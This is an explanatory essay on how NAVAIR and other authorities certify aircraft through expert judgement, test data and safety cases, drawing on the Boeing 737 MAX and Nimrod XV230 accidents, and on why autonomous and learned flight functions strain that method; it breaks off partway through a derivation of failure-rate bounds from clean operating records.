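# Certifying Autonomous Systems by Expert Judgement, Data and Testing, and the Limits of That Method

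## What certification is and what technical area experts do

Aircraft certification is the process by which an authority decides that an aircraft is safe enough to fly and sets the limits within which people may fly it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft in the United States. The armed forces certify their own aircraft, and the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) does this for the US Navy and Marine Corps. NAVAIR grants permission by issuing a flight clearance, a document that allows an aircraft to fly in a particular configuration within stated limits.

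A modern aircraft is too complicated for one person to assess, so NAVAIR divides the work among technical area experts. NAVAIR authorises each expert to review the evidence in one engineering field, such as structures or flight-control software, and to approve that part of the clearance. The approval is a judgement about risk, based on evidence that never covers every case and on the expectation that a qualified human will handle the rest. Both the evidence and that expectation are harder to rely on when software makes its own decisions.

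The fullest public account of the procedure is NAVAIR's *Airworthiness and Cybersafe Process Manual* (2016). According to a summary by HigherGov (2022), a procurement database, NAVAIR cancelled the manual and the earlier instruction behind it on 1 June 2022, when it issued NAVAIRINST 13034.1G. The new instruction appears still to be current. The experts still review each clearance before the airworthiness office releases it, according to NAVAIR's *Non-POR UAS Brief* (2023), a public briefing for units that want to fly uncrewed aircraft from outside NAVAIR's own programmes. The Department of Defense reissued its airworthiness policy for all the services in December 2024 (DoD, 2024). The old manual remains useful for definitions and for how the procedure works, though some details may have changed.

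### From request to clearance

Suppose a programme office, the team that manages one type of aircraft, wants to give a naval helicopter a new autopilot mode that holds a chosen height above the sea. This example is invented, but it follows NAVAIR's steps.

The helicopter's existing clearance covers only the configuration that the experts assessed. New flight-control software makes a new configuration, so the programme office has to request a new or revised clearance. A helicopter needs a clearance before the crew may even turn the rotors. NAVAIR also grades software into three levels by the harm it could do. Software that directly controls the aircraft's motion, such as the height-hold mode, is safety-critical, which is the highest level. The software of a radar warning receiver is at the lowest level.

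Next the programme office and the experts settle which criteria the mode must meet. The usual source is a Department of Defense handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, catalogued as NPFC's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014). Its 527 pages list criteria, standards and methods of compliance for all kinds of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The handbook is guidance only, and nobody may cite it as a requirement. An airworthiness authority uses it to define an aircraft's certification basis, meaning what that aircraft must satisfy. Costello and Adams (2023) point out in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems Within United States Naval Aviation* that the handbook has criteria for software, system safety and vehicle control but none specific to autonomy. They expect the general criteria to apply to autonomous systems anyway, and think the services may need to add specific ones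 as they gain experience.

A successor, MIL-HDBK-516D, came out on 29 May 2026. The consultancy Dayton Aerospace described the changes in *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026). Each criterion now consists of a standard and a method of compliance. The method separates checks that engineers must finish before flight testing from those that can wait until operational use or testing, and classes every check as examination, analysis, demonstration or test.

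The programme office negotiates a written agreement with the experts, called the Engineering Data Requirements Agreement Plan, because the criteria alone do not specify what it must hand in. The plan describes in detail the data the experts will need before they can have confidence in the system. NAVAIR expects some departure from the plan, because nobody knows every characteristic of a system before it exists. The negotiation is important because it is when an expert decides what would persuade him, and for a familiar function he already has a good idea of what that is.

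The programme office then submits certification evidence. Naval documents call each item an artifact. According to Costello and Xu's *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (2020), artifacts range from a subject matter expert's opinion to detailed engineering analysis, and are often data sets that characterise how the system performs. For the height-hold mode, the opinion might come from an engineer who worked on a similar mode in an older helicopter. The analysis might trace what happens when the radar altimeter fails. The data set would record how far the helicopter strayed from the chosen height at various speeds, weights and wind strengths.

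In a later paper, *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation* (2023), Costello and Xu write that NAVAIR's processes require tests of all possible conditions. That cannot be literally true even here, because wind and weight vary continuously. Engineers test at chosen points and reason about the conditions between them, and an expert's judgement is in large part about whether that reasoning is justified.

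Each expert reviews the items in their field, identifies the risks there and approves their portion. NAVAIR combines the approvals into one clearance for the whole aircraft. Suppose the flight-control expert finds that the mode reacts late when the altimeter loses its signal over very smooth water. The programme office could repair the fault, the clearance could forbid use of the mode below a certain height, or the risk could remain and someone would have to accept it.

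Under the 2016 manual, the experts identify a risk, but a separate authority at the appropriate level accepts it. If the risk is graded high or serious, the fleet or test unit that will fly the aircraft must also concur. The DoD policy also requires the appropriate authority to accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after mitigation, before flight. It requires the airworthiness organisation to be independent enough of the acquisition programme to assess it objectively. An expert therefore need not believe that a system is free of danger, but must be able to describe the danger well enough for a senior official to decide whether to accept it.

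The airworthiness office makes the last review and releases the clearance. NAVAIR sets out the short form as a naval message of seven paragraphs:

1. the aircraft and the subject of the clearance
2. the configuration that the experts assessed
3. the limits
4. procedures, warnings, cautions and notes
5. the expiry date
6. points of contact
7. other remarks, including any accepted risk above the normal level

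The limits reduce the risk, and the warnings describe the remaining risk to the operator. By the briefing's estimates, the whole sequence takes about six to nine weeks for an uncrewed aircraft from outside NAVAIR's programmes. A new type of aircraft needs a qualification plan that covers its entire life.

A clearance is not an order to fly or an authorisation to test, and it does not guarantee that the system will perform its intended function. In the master's thesis *Requirement Verification and Systems Engineering Technical Review (SETR) on a Commercial Derivative Aircraft Program* (Naval Postgraduate School), Thomas (2017) illustrates the last point with a radio. Its transmissions must not disturb the flight-control computer, which is a matter of airworthiness, but whether it reaches the required range is a matter of performance. The two are fairly easy to separate for a radio, but hardly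 separable for software that chooses a safe place to land, because a poor choice is both a performance failure and a hazard.

### Interim and permanent clearances

The height-hold mode would first fly under an interim clearance. NAVAIR issues these for new aircraft, non-standard configurations and flight outside the approved limits, and they expire on a fixed date or when a stated condition occurs. Most are for research and testing, though deployed units sometimes get them. Test aircraft that will never join the fleet may fly under a tailored set of technical standards, because the interim clearance limits them to a particular place, period and purpose.

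NAVAIR can also issue an interim clearance when the analysis supports safety of flight but the data leave doubts about airworthiness, such as the probability of losing the aircraft. It documents and mitigates the risks before issuing the clearance, and the decision to fly then becomes an operational one.

A permanent clearance, unlike an interim one, consists of the manuals that crews use every day, chiefly NATOPS, which contains the aircraft's operating procedures, limitations and training requirements. When testing ends, the programme office moves the relevant limits and procedures from the interim clearance into those manuals. If several clearances cover the same aircraft, the crew must follow the strictest limits in any of them.

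News of a successful demonstration can obscure this distinction. In 2015 the Navy's uncrewed X-47 refuelled in flight from a tanker, and NASA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had carried out a similar study in 2006. Costello and Xu note in their 2023 paper that both programmes flew under interim clearances written for the demonstration, with numerous precautions and with a human supervising or taking part. The flights showed that an aircraft could do the task under those conditions, but they did not produce a permanent clearance for squadrons to do it routinely. Costello and Xu report that the Navy had no method for certifying an uncrewed aircraft to refuel autonomously.

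### Accepting a risk and showing compliance

Civil certification has a stricter rule than military certification. Thomas writes that the FAA requires full compliance with its safety standards, while NAVAIR allows levels of safety risk that increasingly senior officials may accept. Costello and Adams describe the same difference for software. Both systems require more rigorous development and testing when failure would have worse consequences. If a military developer has not completed the tasks expected for safety-critical software, the experts can identify the resulting risk and the appropriate authority can accept it. A civil applicant does not have this option, and the aircraft might not be certified if its software fails to meet the objectives for its level.

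Civil and military authorities still use each other's work. The Department of Defense may base its own approval on an FAA certificate once its airworthiness authority has dealt with any differences in configuration, flight profile, use and environment.

How far risk acceptance can stretch is clearest in the three categories that NAVAIR uses for uncrewed aircraft.

| Category | Engineering basis | Flight over people | Target rate of loss |
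|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standards similar to those for crewed aircraft | Unrestricted | At most 1 aircraft in 100,000 flight hours |
| 2 | Standards tailored to the aircraft | Not over densely populated areas | At most 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
| 3 | No accepted standard, or too little data to check against one | Only over empty or sparsely populated areas, and never intentionally over people | More than 1 in 10,000 flight hours, or unknown |

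The third category allows an aircraft of unknown reliability to fly legally. NAVAIR assumes that the aircraft will crash at some point, and the sponsor signs a letter acknowledging the higher probability of loss. The request includes a description of the intended use, a data sheet, operating manuals and a questionnaire about hazards on the test range. The experts concentrate on limits that protect people and ships.

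This gives autonomous software a route to certification. If the worst an error can do is destroy the aircraft, the authority does not need to know how often the software errs. That route is no longer available once the aircraft carries passengers or works near people, as the large landing helicopter that Costello and Xu studied in 2020 is meant to do. DoD policy lets an authority leave out the danger to aircrew when none are aboard, but someone must still identify and accept the danger to people on the ground. That requires estimating the risk, and Costello and Xu list the difficulty of measuring risk objectively among the known obstacles to certifying autonomy. The flexibility of the military system helps only to the extent that the experts can describe the risk they are asking an official to accept.

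### The human whom the process takes for granted

When NAVAIR clears an aircraft, it certifies that a qualified pilot can safely carry out the mission with it, rather than certifying the aircraft alone. Costello and Xu (2023) write that the "one overarching assumption" in the standards the technical fields rely on is that a human will be in or on the loop. Costello and Adams, using definitions from an industry standard, describe a human as in the loop when the system cannot perform its function without them, on the loop when the system can act by itself but the human can still guide it, and out of the loop when the human cannot intervene.

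Under current policy, the clearance depends on a qualified person reading the aircraft's limits and acting on them. The DoD instruction requires anyone who operates a military aircraft to hold a pilot's rating or a qualification as an operator of uncrewed aircraft, and the crew must receive a manual of limits and emergency procedures before flight. For example, a warning about late altimeter readings over smooth water helps only if someone remembers it at the right moment and climbs.

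The assumption also explains why the Navy has not needed a technical area expert in choosing where to land. The experts assess the machine, while a commanding officer separately assesses the pilot's judgement and must come to trust the pilot's decisions when things go wrong. If software chooses where to land, that choice becomes part of the aircraft and an expert has to approve it, but the traditional division of labour gives experts little practice in doing so.

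Taking the pilot out of the cockpit does not by itself make an aircraft difficult to certify. NAVAIR cleared the MQ-8 Fire Scout, a large uncrewed helicopter, to fly without a qualified helicopter commander. According to Costello and Xu, an air vehicle operator remained responsible for its safe operation and, before the flight, programmed the parts of the mission that it would fly without further input. If the radio link failed, the aircraft flew a preplanned route to a preplanned point and landed there automatically, without evaluating the landing point. On that description, the aircraft could not have decided to land elsewhere if someone had parked a lorry there after the planning was done.

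The experts could assess such a machine by familiar methods. They could measure how accurately it follows the route, whether it detects the loss of the link, and how close to the chosen point it lands. A person had decided before take-off whether the point was a good place to land a helicopter, which was the only question that called for judgement.

### Automated, autonomous and "non-deterministic"

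The MQ-8 is automated, as the naval papers use the word. It acts without human input, but only in ways that its designers or operator specified in advance. An autopilot that flies the published approach to a runway is also automated. An autonomous system chooses its own actions in situations that nobody programmed or anticipated individually. For example, an autonomous helicopter might survey an unfamiliar field, pick a landing spot and abandon it when a person walks onto it.

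Whether an aircraft is autonomous doesn't depend on how much a person supervises it. An MQ-8 that has lost its link is still only automated, even though nobody can control it, and a person could watch an autonomous helicopter throughout and be able to override it. Costello and Adams allow for such supervised autonomy, but for their discussion they assume that nobody is in or on the loop. This case is harder because it removes the person who was supposed to catch the experts' omissions.

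The same literature often calls autonomous behaviour "non-deterministic", which causes confusion. Costello and Adams use the term both for a system that has several potential outputs for a single input and for one whose exact behaviour nobody can predict from the input conditions. They treat these properties as equivalent, though a system can have either one without the other.

Consider their own example, an uncrewed aircraft that refuels in flight with the help of a neural network. The network takes a camera image and calculates the position of the drogue, the basket at the end of the tanker's hose. It is a learned function: its behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that a training process adjusted on example data. One can write it as

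*y = f(x; w)*

where *x* is the image, *w* stands for all the weights and *y* is the calculated position. Once the developers stop training, *w* no longer changes and *f* is a fixed formula. The same image can then give the same position every time, provided that the program draws no random numbers and the computer carries out its arithmetic in the same way. On the several-outputs definition, this network is deterministic.

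Nobody can predict what the system will do for every possible input. A small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of these are meaningless speckle that no camera will ever record, but the realistic ones, with every combination of sun, cloud, spray and angle, are still far too many to test.

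The height-hold mode also faces endless combinations of wind and weight, but an engineer can reason about its behaviour with an equation. In the equation's simplest form, the correction is proportional to the error in height, so if the mode behaves well when the aircraft is 10 feet low and when it is 20 feet low, she has grounds to expect good behaviour at 15. She has a formula for the network too, and can compute the answer for any image she is given, but she has no short description of the formula that she could use to predict the answers for images she has not tried. Two pictures that look alike to a person may produce different answers.

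An expert who mistakes this for randomness will ask for the wrong evidence. Repeating the same test many times and counting the failures works for a random system, but a frozen network gives the same result every time it receives an identical image. The expert needs varied inputs and an argument that the variety resembles what the aircraft will meet.

The problem also affects systems that don't use neural networks. Costello and Xu give a simplified rule for an autonomous landing, in which the aircraft aborts and holds at a set point if the landing zone is no longer clear. The rule is deterministic, and an engineer could check it on paper. The uncertainty comes from the many ways a landing zone can be clear or not, and from the sensors that have to detect the difference.

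A network that keeps learning in service does not fit well with a clearance tied to one defined configuration, because its weights change and it may give a different answer for the same image a month later. NAVAIR's 2016 manual allowed clearances under which software could change without a fresh review, but generally only in flight tests of systems that could not affect the aircraft's airworthiness. Under such a rule, experts would have to review every update to a safety-critical network, so a developer has good reason to freeze the weights before asking for a clearance.

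## Expert judgement drawn from earlier systems

An expert who reviews a new system usually starts by comparing it with an earlier one. In the example of the helicopter that gains a height-hold mode, the flight-control expert would look for the nearest earlier design, perhaps a similar mode on an older naval helicopter, and ask what went wrong with it. If a false altimeter reading once made the older helicopter descend towards the water, she checks whether the same could happen with the new mode. She then lists the differences between the designs, such as a new altimeter or a faster actuator, and asks for analysis or tests of those, while accepting a short argument for the features the designs share.

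Comparing a new aircraft with earlier ones takes far less time than reviewing every part as if nobody had built an aircraft before, and it uses the lessons of earlier accidents. But the expert has to choose a suitable predecessor and notice where it stops being a reliable guide. If she overestimates how similar the two designs are, she will ask for too little evidence about the parts that differ.

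### When experience deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when an experienced person's judgement is reliable. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often professional intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure. The two psychologists reported that they agreed far more than they had expected.

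They treat skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation reminds the expert of something they have learned, and that memory supplies the answer. This works only if the environment is regular enough for the cue to be reliable and the expert has had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot babies with a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, because events on that scale are too irregular for anyone to learn.

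An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. It often reflects how well the information fits together rather than how good it is, so consistent but weak evidence can persuade an expert more than it should. Kahneman and Klein also describe "fractionated expertise", meaning skill at some parts of a job but not others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. Neither the professional nor an observer can easily tell where the skill stops. Larrick and Feiler's later review, *Expertise in Decision Making*, describes a consensus that expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

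Applying Kahneman and Klein's conditions to a technical area expert is an inference, because they did not study certifiers. The physical side of the work seems to fit those conditions. Metal fatigues and wings stall in much the same way from one aircraft to the next, and an expert who predicts the result of a flight test can find out within weeks whether the prediction was right.

An expert gets much poorer feedback when he accepts a remote risk. Suppose he approves a fault that he expects to destroy one aircraft in 10 million flight hours, and the fleet flies 500,000 hours before he retires. If he is right, the chance that no aircraft is lost is about 95 per cent. If the fault destroys aircraft ten times as often as he expected, the chance is still about 61 per cent, so he could retire without learning that he was badly wrong.

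A certifier also has advantages that a fire commander lacks, such as weeks to think, calculations and colleagues. These help him answer the questions he decides to ask, but intuition probably has more influence over which questions he chooses.

### Scoring experts against known answers

An organisation can measure an expert's judgement instead of relying on reputation. The mathematician Roger Cooke designed a method for this called the Classical Model. The analyst mixes the questions of interest with "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives three numbers: a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. If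 her probabilities are accurate, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values should fall into those ranges over many seed questions.

The calibration score measures whether they do. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. The analyst first measures the gap between the fractions that actually fell in each bin, *s*, and the fractions that should have, *p*:

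*I(s; p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)*

With *N* seed questions, the analyst then compares 2*N* × *I* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least that large by bad luck. Here are three invented experts who each answered 20 seed questions:

| Expert | True values in each bin | Calibration score |
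|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | About 0.10 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | About 0.00014 |

Expert C is overconfident. Ten of the 20 true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only two.

An expert could earn a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke added an information score that rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, and extends it by 10 per cent at each end. The score measures how much more concentrated the expert's estimate is than an even spread over that interval, averaged over all the questions. Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Expert B's calibration is more than 700 times C's, so C would need an information score more than 700 times B's to earn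 the same weight.

A certification authority could draw its seed questions from flight tests. Before the height-hold flights, each expert could give a range for the largest height error at 20 test points, and the flights would supply the answers. This would add a step to the flight clearance procedure and give the experts the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein require.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the method on 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They calculated the weights from about 80 per cent of each study's questions, scored the weighted panel on the rest, and averaged the results over the possible splits. The weighted panel beat an equally weighted panel in 42 of the 49 studies. If weighting made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 2 times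 in 10 million. The improvement came from narrower ranges. The weighted panels were modestly less well calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted panels.

They also shuffled the answers among the members of each panel to see whether the best experts had just been lucky. The real experts differed from one another far more than shuffling could produce, so some really were better judges of their own uncertainty.

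*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. This figure does not measure aircraft certifiers, but it is a reason for caution about a procedure in which one person's approval can be enough for a whole field.

The method has critics, and much of its validation comes from its inventor. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that an earlier comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to score the panels. The 2020 study meets that objection by splitting the questions. Sample size is a harder problem. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements, but a typical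 exercise has about 10 questions.

Calleo adds that related questions can make good experts look bad. If all 20 height-hold tests took place in the same unusually rough air, every expert's ranges might miss in the same direction for that one reason. In his simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68 per cent of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5 per cent. Questions about a single aircraft would often be related in this way. Seed questions also can't test experts on matters whose answers nobody yet knows.

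### The Boeing 737 MAX

Experienced people misjudged how far an earlier design could guide them on the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the size and position of the MAX's engines led Boeing to add a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS, which was automated rather than autonomous, could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

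Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, according to the German broadcaster DW. The FAA then asked a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight-control system. Most of what follows comes from JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

MCAS had a predecessor in a military tanker based on Boeing's 767 airliner, which is partly why Boeing's engineers did not consider the function "new or novel". The tanker's version and the first version for the MAX worked only at high speed. During flight tests, the MAX behaved unacceptably near the stall, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds by adding values to a table that the software used. Boeing did not update the safety assessment, because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. JATR saw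 no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later software. It concluded that Boeing should have presented MCAS to the FAA as novel, because the MAX version differed in important ways from the tanker's.

The certification rules encouraged the same mistake. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft need only assess the changed parts and the areas that the change affects. The sensor that measures the angle at which air meets the aircraft was the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect it. But MCAS relied on that sensor, so a sensor fault could now have a new consequence. JATR recommended that reviewers also look at areas *affecting* a change.

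#### What the reviewers knew

Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but Boeing passed on the information in fragments, to groups that were not in contact with one another. JATR could not see what Boeing had said in its briefings, but it reviewed the formal certification documents and concluded that the FAA's specialists would not have learned from them how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The hazard analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design. The removal of MCAS from the draft crew manual during certification also left the FAA board that assesses pilot training without a full understanding of the system.

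The analysis relied on pilots to correct an erroneous activation. FAA guidance for test flights often assumed that a pilot needs one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react, and manufacturers appeared to use this as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

*0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees*

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. Boeing also reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the balance of the aircraft after each.

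JATR found no studies to support the four seconds. A NASA study had found that qualified airline pilots took substantially longer, even for malfunctions they were expecting. The three-second figure appears to date from a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. JATR also distinguished between a test pilot, who knows which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, and an airline pilot on a routine flight, who isn't expecting one. Boeing often used test pilots to validate important design decisions. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists test pilots among the professions with genuine expertise, but knowing how to handle a malfunction is different from being able to predict how a surprised airline pilot will handle it. This looks like fractionated expertise, though JATR does not use the term.

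#### What happened

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found in their final report (2019) that one angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. The false reading triggered MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly brought it back up, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The false reading also set off other warnings that divided the crew's attention. In its analysis, Boeing had not adequately considered the combination of repeated MCAS activations and other warnings.

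Nine days later, the FAA told crews in an emergency directive how to respond when the stabiliser moves without a command. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off. According to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report (2019), the crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser but then could not move it by hand. JATR explains that the force needed to turn the hand wheel increases with speed and with how far the stabiliser has moved.

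#### Whether expertise failed

A defender of expert review could reply that the FAA's specialists lacked the information they needed to judge MCAS. JATR's findings give that reply considerable support. The panel believed that fully informed specialists would probably have demanded a separate analysis of MCAS, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's main pitch control.

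Expert judgement had also become less independent. The FAA first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf. JATR found signs of undue pressure on those employees. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers.

But missing information was only part of the problem. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the FAA lacked expertise and that Boeing had withheld information, and JATR found that some engineers in the FAA office had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the programme. More importantly, Boeing's experienced engineers had access to the design and still misjudged how similar MCAS was to earlier systems. With better communication, the FAA might have caught their error.

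A defender can also cite the safety record. JATR's chair writes in his covering letter that airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that only one airline passenger died in the United States in more than ten years. He credits certification with a major role in both results. This is strong evidence that the whole system works well for conventional airliners. It is weaker evidence for expert review by itself, because pilots, mechanics and controllers also prevent accidents. We cannot tell from the figures how often pilots made up for weak approvals, so they are a poor guide to how safe an aircraft would be without a pilot.

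### The safety case and its readers

Experts can make their reasoning easier to check by writing it out as a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. British military aviation and the offshore oil industry use safety cases, and some regulators now expect them for driverless cars.

A safety case starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence or a stated assumption. For the height-hold mode, the main claim might be that the mode will not fly the helicopter into the sea. It could rest on three smaller claims: that the software detects a false altimeter reading, that it warns the crew, and that the crew climbs in time. Test data might support the first two. The third needs evidence about real crews, and a reviewer can see at once if there is none.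 A safety case for MCAS that set out the four-second assumption this way would at least have given reviewers a reason to ask where the figure came from.

The usual criticism of safety cases is that people write and read them to confirm what they already believe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and tend to overlook other evidence, so she recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

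The best-known example is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005 for a Ministry of Defence project team, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that people in all three organisations assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and about 30 per cent were unclassified. He concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

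The Nimrod's reviewers relied on its past record in place of a safety argument. The aircraft had flown for decades with fuel and very hot pipes close together, and the absence of a fatal fire was weaker evidence of safety than they thought. The 737 MAX documents have a similar weakness. JATR described a perception that Boeing's hazard assessments recorded a design that was already settled, when their purpose was to find hazards in time to change it.

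It is harder to establish how often a careful reviewer misses a flaw in a safety case. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) collects errors of reasoning from real safety arguments. It shows that authors make such errors, but it does not measure how many of them reviewers catch. The charge of confirmation bias therefore rests mainly on accident investigations and on psychological research on people in general. Accident investigations cannot give a failure rate, because they start from cases in which review failed.

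Kahneman and Klein recommend a low-effort remedy called a premortem. Team members imagine that their plan has already ended in disaster, and each spends two minutes writing down the reasons. The exercise lets people voice doubts that an organisation tends to suppress once it has committed to a plan. Reviewers of the height-hold mode could imagine that the helicopter has flown into the sea, list possible explanations, and check whether the safety case addresses each one.

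### Systems without a close predecessor

Autonomy weakens the comparison with earlier systems. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, states that no method existed for certifying an autonomous vehicle to make decisions that the Navy reserves for qualified pilots. He also found that an autonomous landing system worked under controlled conditions but failed in conditions nobody had anticipated.

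An expert can still compare an autonomous helicopter's engine, rotor and radio link with earlier ones, and her judgement of those parts should be as reliable as before. However, the nearest predecessor to the system that chooses a landing place is a human pilot. A commanding officer may trust a pilot to make that choice, but this trust does not give engineers a record of design faults to consult.

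Later versions of an autonomous system will have predecessors, but the way learned functions work suggests that experts may find it hard to judge how similar two versions are. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it changed values in a table, and the rest of the software may have looked much the same. Retraining a neural network is a similar change on a far larger scale, because millions of weights can change while the program stays identical. An expert who compared the two versions line by line would learn little about how their behaviour differs, and would need new tests to find out.

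The shortage of feedback is also partly inferred. The Navy flew its demonstrations of autonomous tasks under interim clearances, so few experts can have approved an autonomous function and then watched it in routine service for years. Human supervision of the flights may distort what experts learn. If a safety pilot takes control whenever a landing looks doubtful, nobody finds out which of those landings would have ended badly. Experts may then distrust behaviour that was safe, or trust the aircraft when it was the pilot who prevented accidents. Kahneman and Klein, borrowing a term from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, call an environment "wicked" when people learn the wrong lessons from its feedback.

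Dividing review among separate fields was a documented weakness for MCAS and is probably one for autonomy. JATR found that nobody had assessed MCAS as one complete function, because the analyses were scattered across several documents and groups. An autonomous landing would involve at least as many fields. A sensor expert could correctly approve the camera, a software expert the program and a flight-control expert the descent, yet the aircraft might still land beside a crowd because the camera was accurate enough for navigation but not for detecting people in long grass. Someone has to review the decision as a whole, and that job does not obviously belong to any of the traditional fields.

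#### Reviewers who understand AI

The reviewer of a learned function would also need to know how such functions fail. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025), from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) and its autonomy task force of members from universities, industry and government, names safety assurance and workforce skills as the two most critical gaps in the field. The report covers the whole aerospace workforce, from schoolchildren to experienced professionals, so it is only indirect evidence of a shortage among certifiers. There is a precedent for such a shortage in human factors, a neighbouring speciality. In its 2019 review of the 737 MAX, JATR found that the FAA had very few human factors experts on its certification staff, although problems between people and machines were central to recent accidents.

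Aerospace America, the AIAA's magazine, reported on a panel of experts from NASA and industry who dismissed as a myth the idea that certifying aircraft with AI would need a whole new set of assurance methods. They pointed to familiar tools, such as clear requirements, traceability and hazard assessments. Several worked for companies that want regulators to approve autonomous aircraft, so they had an interest in reaching that view, but it is reasonable. In a hazard assessment, for instance, engineers ask what happens if a function gives a wrong output, and they can ask that whether the function is a neural network or a table of numbers.

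The panel's view is compatible with the AIAA's concern about skills, and NASA's Natasha Neogi contributed to both. A method can be sound even when too few people know how to apply it. The quality of a landing system's hazard assessment depends on which errors the reviewer thinks to consider, and a reviewer who has never seen a network mistake a shadow for a ditch may leave that error out. Kim Wasson, a panellist from the aircraft company Joby, said that industry needs agencies that are both deeply expert and independent.

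An authority could struggle to find reviewers who are both expert and independent. If most of the people who understand a learned function work for its developer, the authority can delegate the review to them and lose some independence, or keep the review and rely on its own staff, who know less. The FAA delegated much of the Boeing 737 MAX review while its own office was short of specialists, so it had difficulty checking the delegated work.

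## Operating hours and simulated hours

An authority that is short of expert reviewers can also look at a system's operating record. If a fleet has flown for years without a particular failure, that is evidence about the system itself and doesn't depend on what anyone remembers about an older design. Simple statistics show how strong this evidence is, and for the rarest and worst failures it is much weaker than most people expect.

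### What a clean record supports

Suppose the height-hold mode has flown for 500 hours without failing. An engineer can calculate how high the failure rate could be before that result became unlikely, but she can't conclude that the mode will never fail.

Call the failure rate *λ* per hour and assume that it stays constant. Divide *t* hours of flying into *n* short intervals. The chance of a failure in each is about *λt/n*, so the chance of getting through all of them is *(1 − λt/n)ⁿ*. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

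*P(no failures in t hours) = e^(−λt)*

The engineer then finds the rate at which a clean record would happen by luck only 5 per cent of the time:

*e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/t ≈ 3/t*

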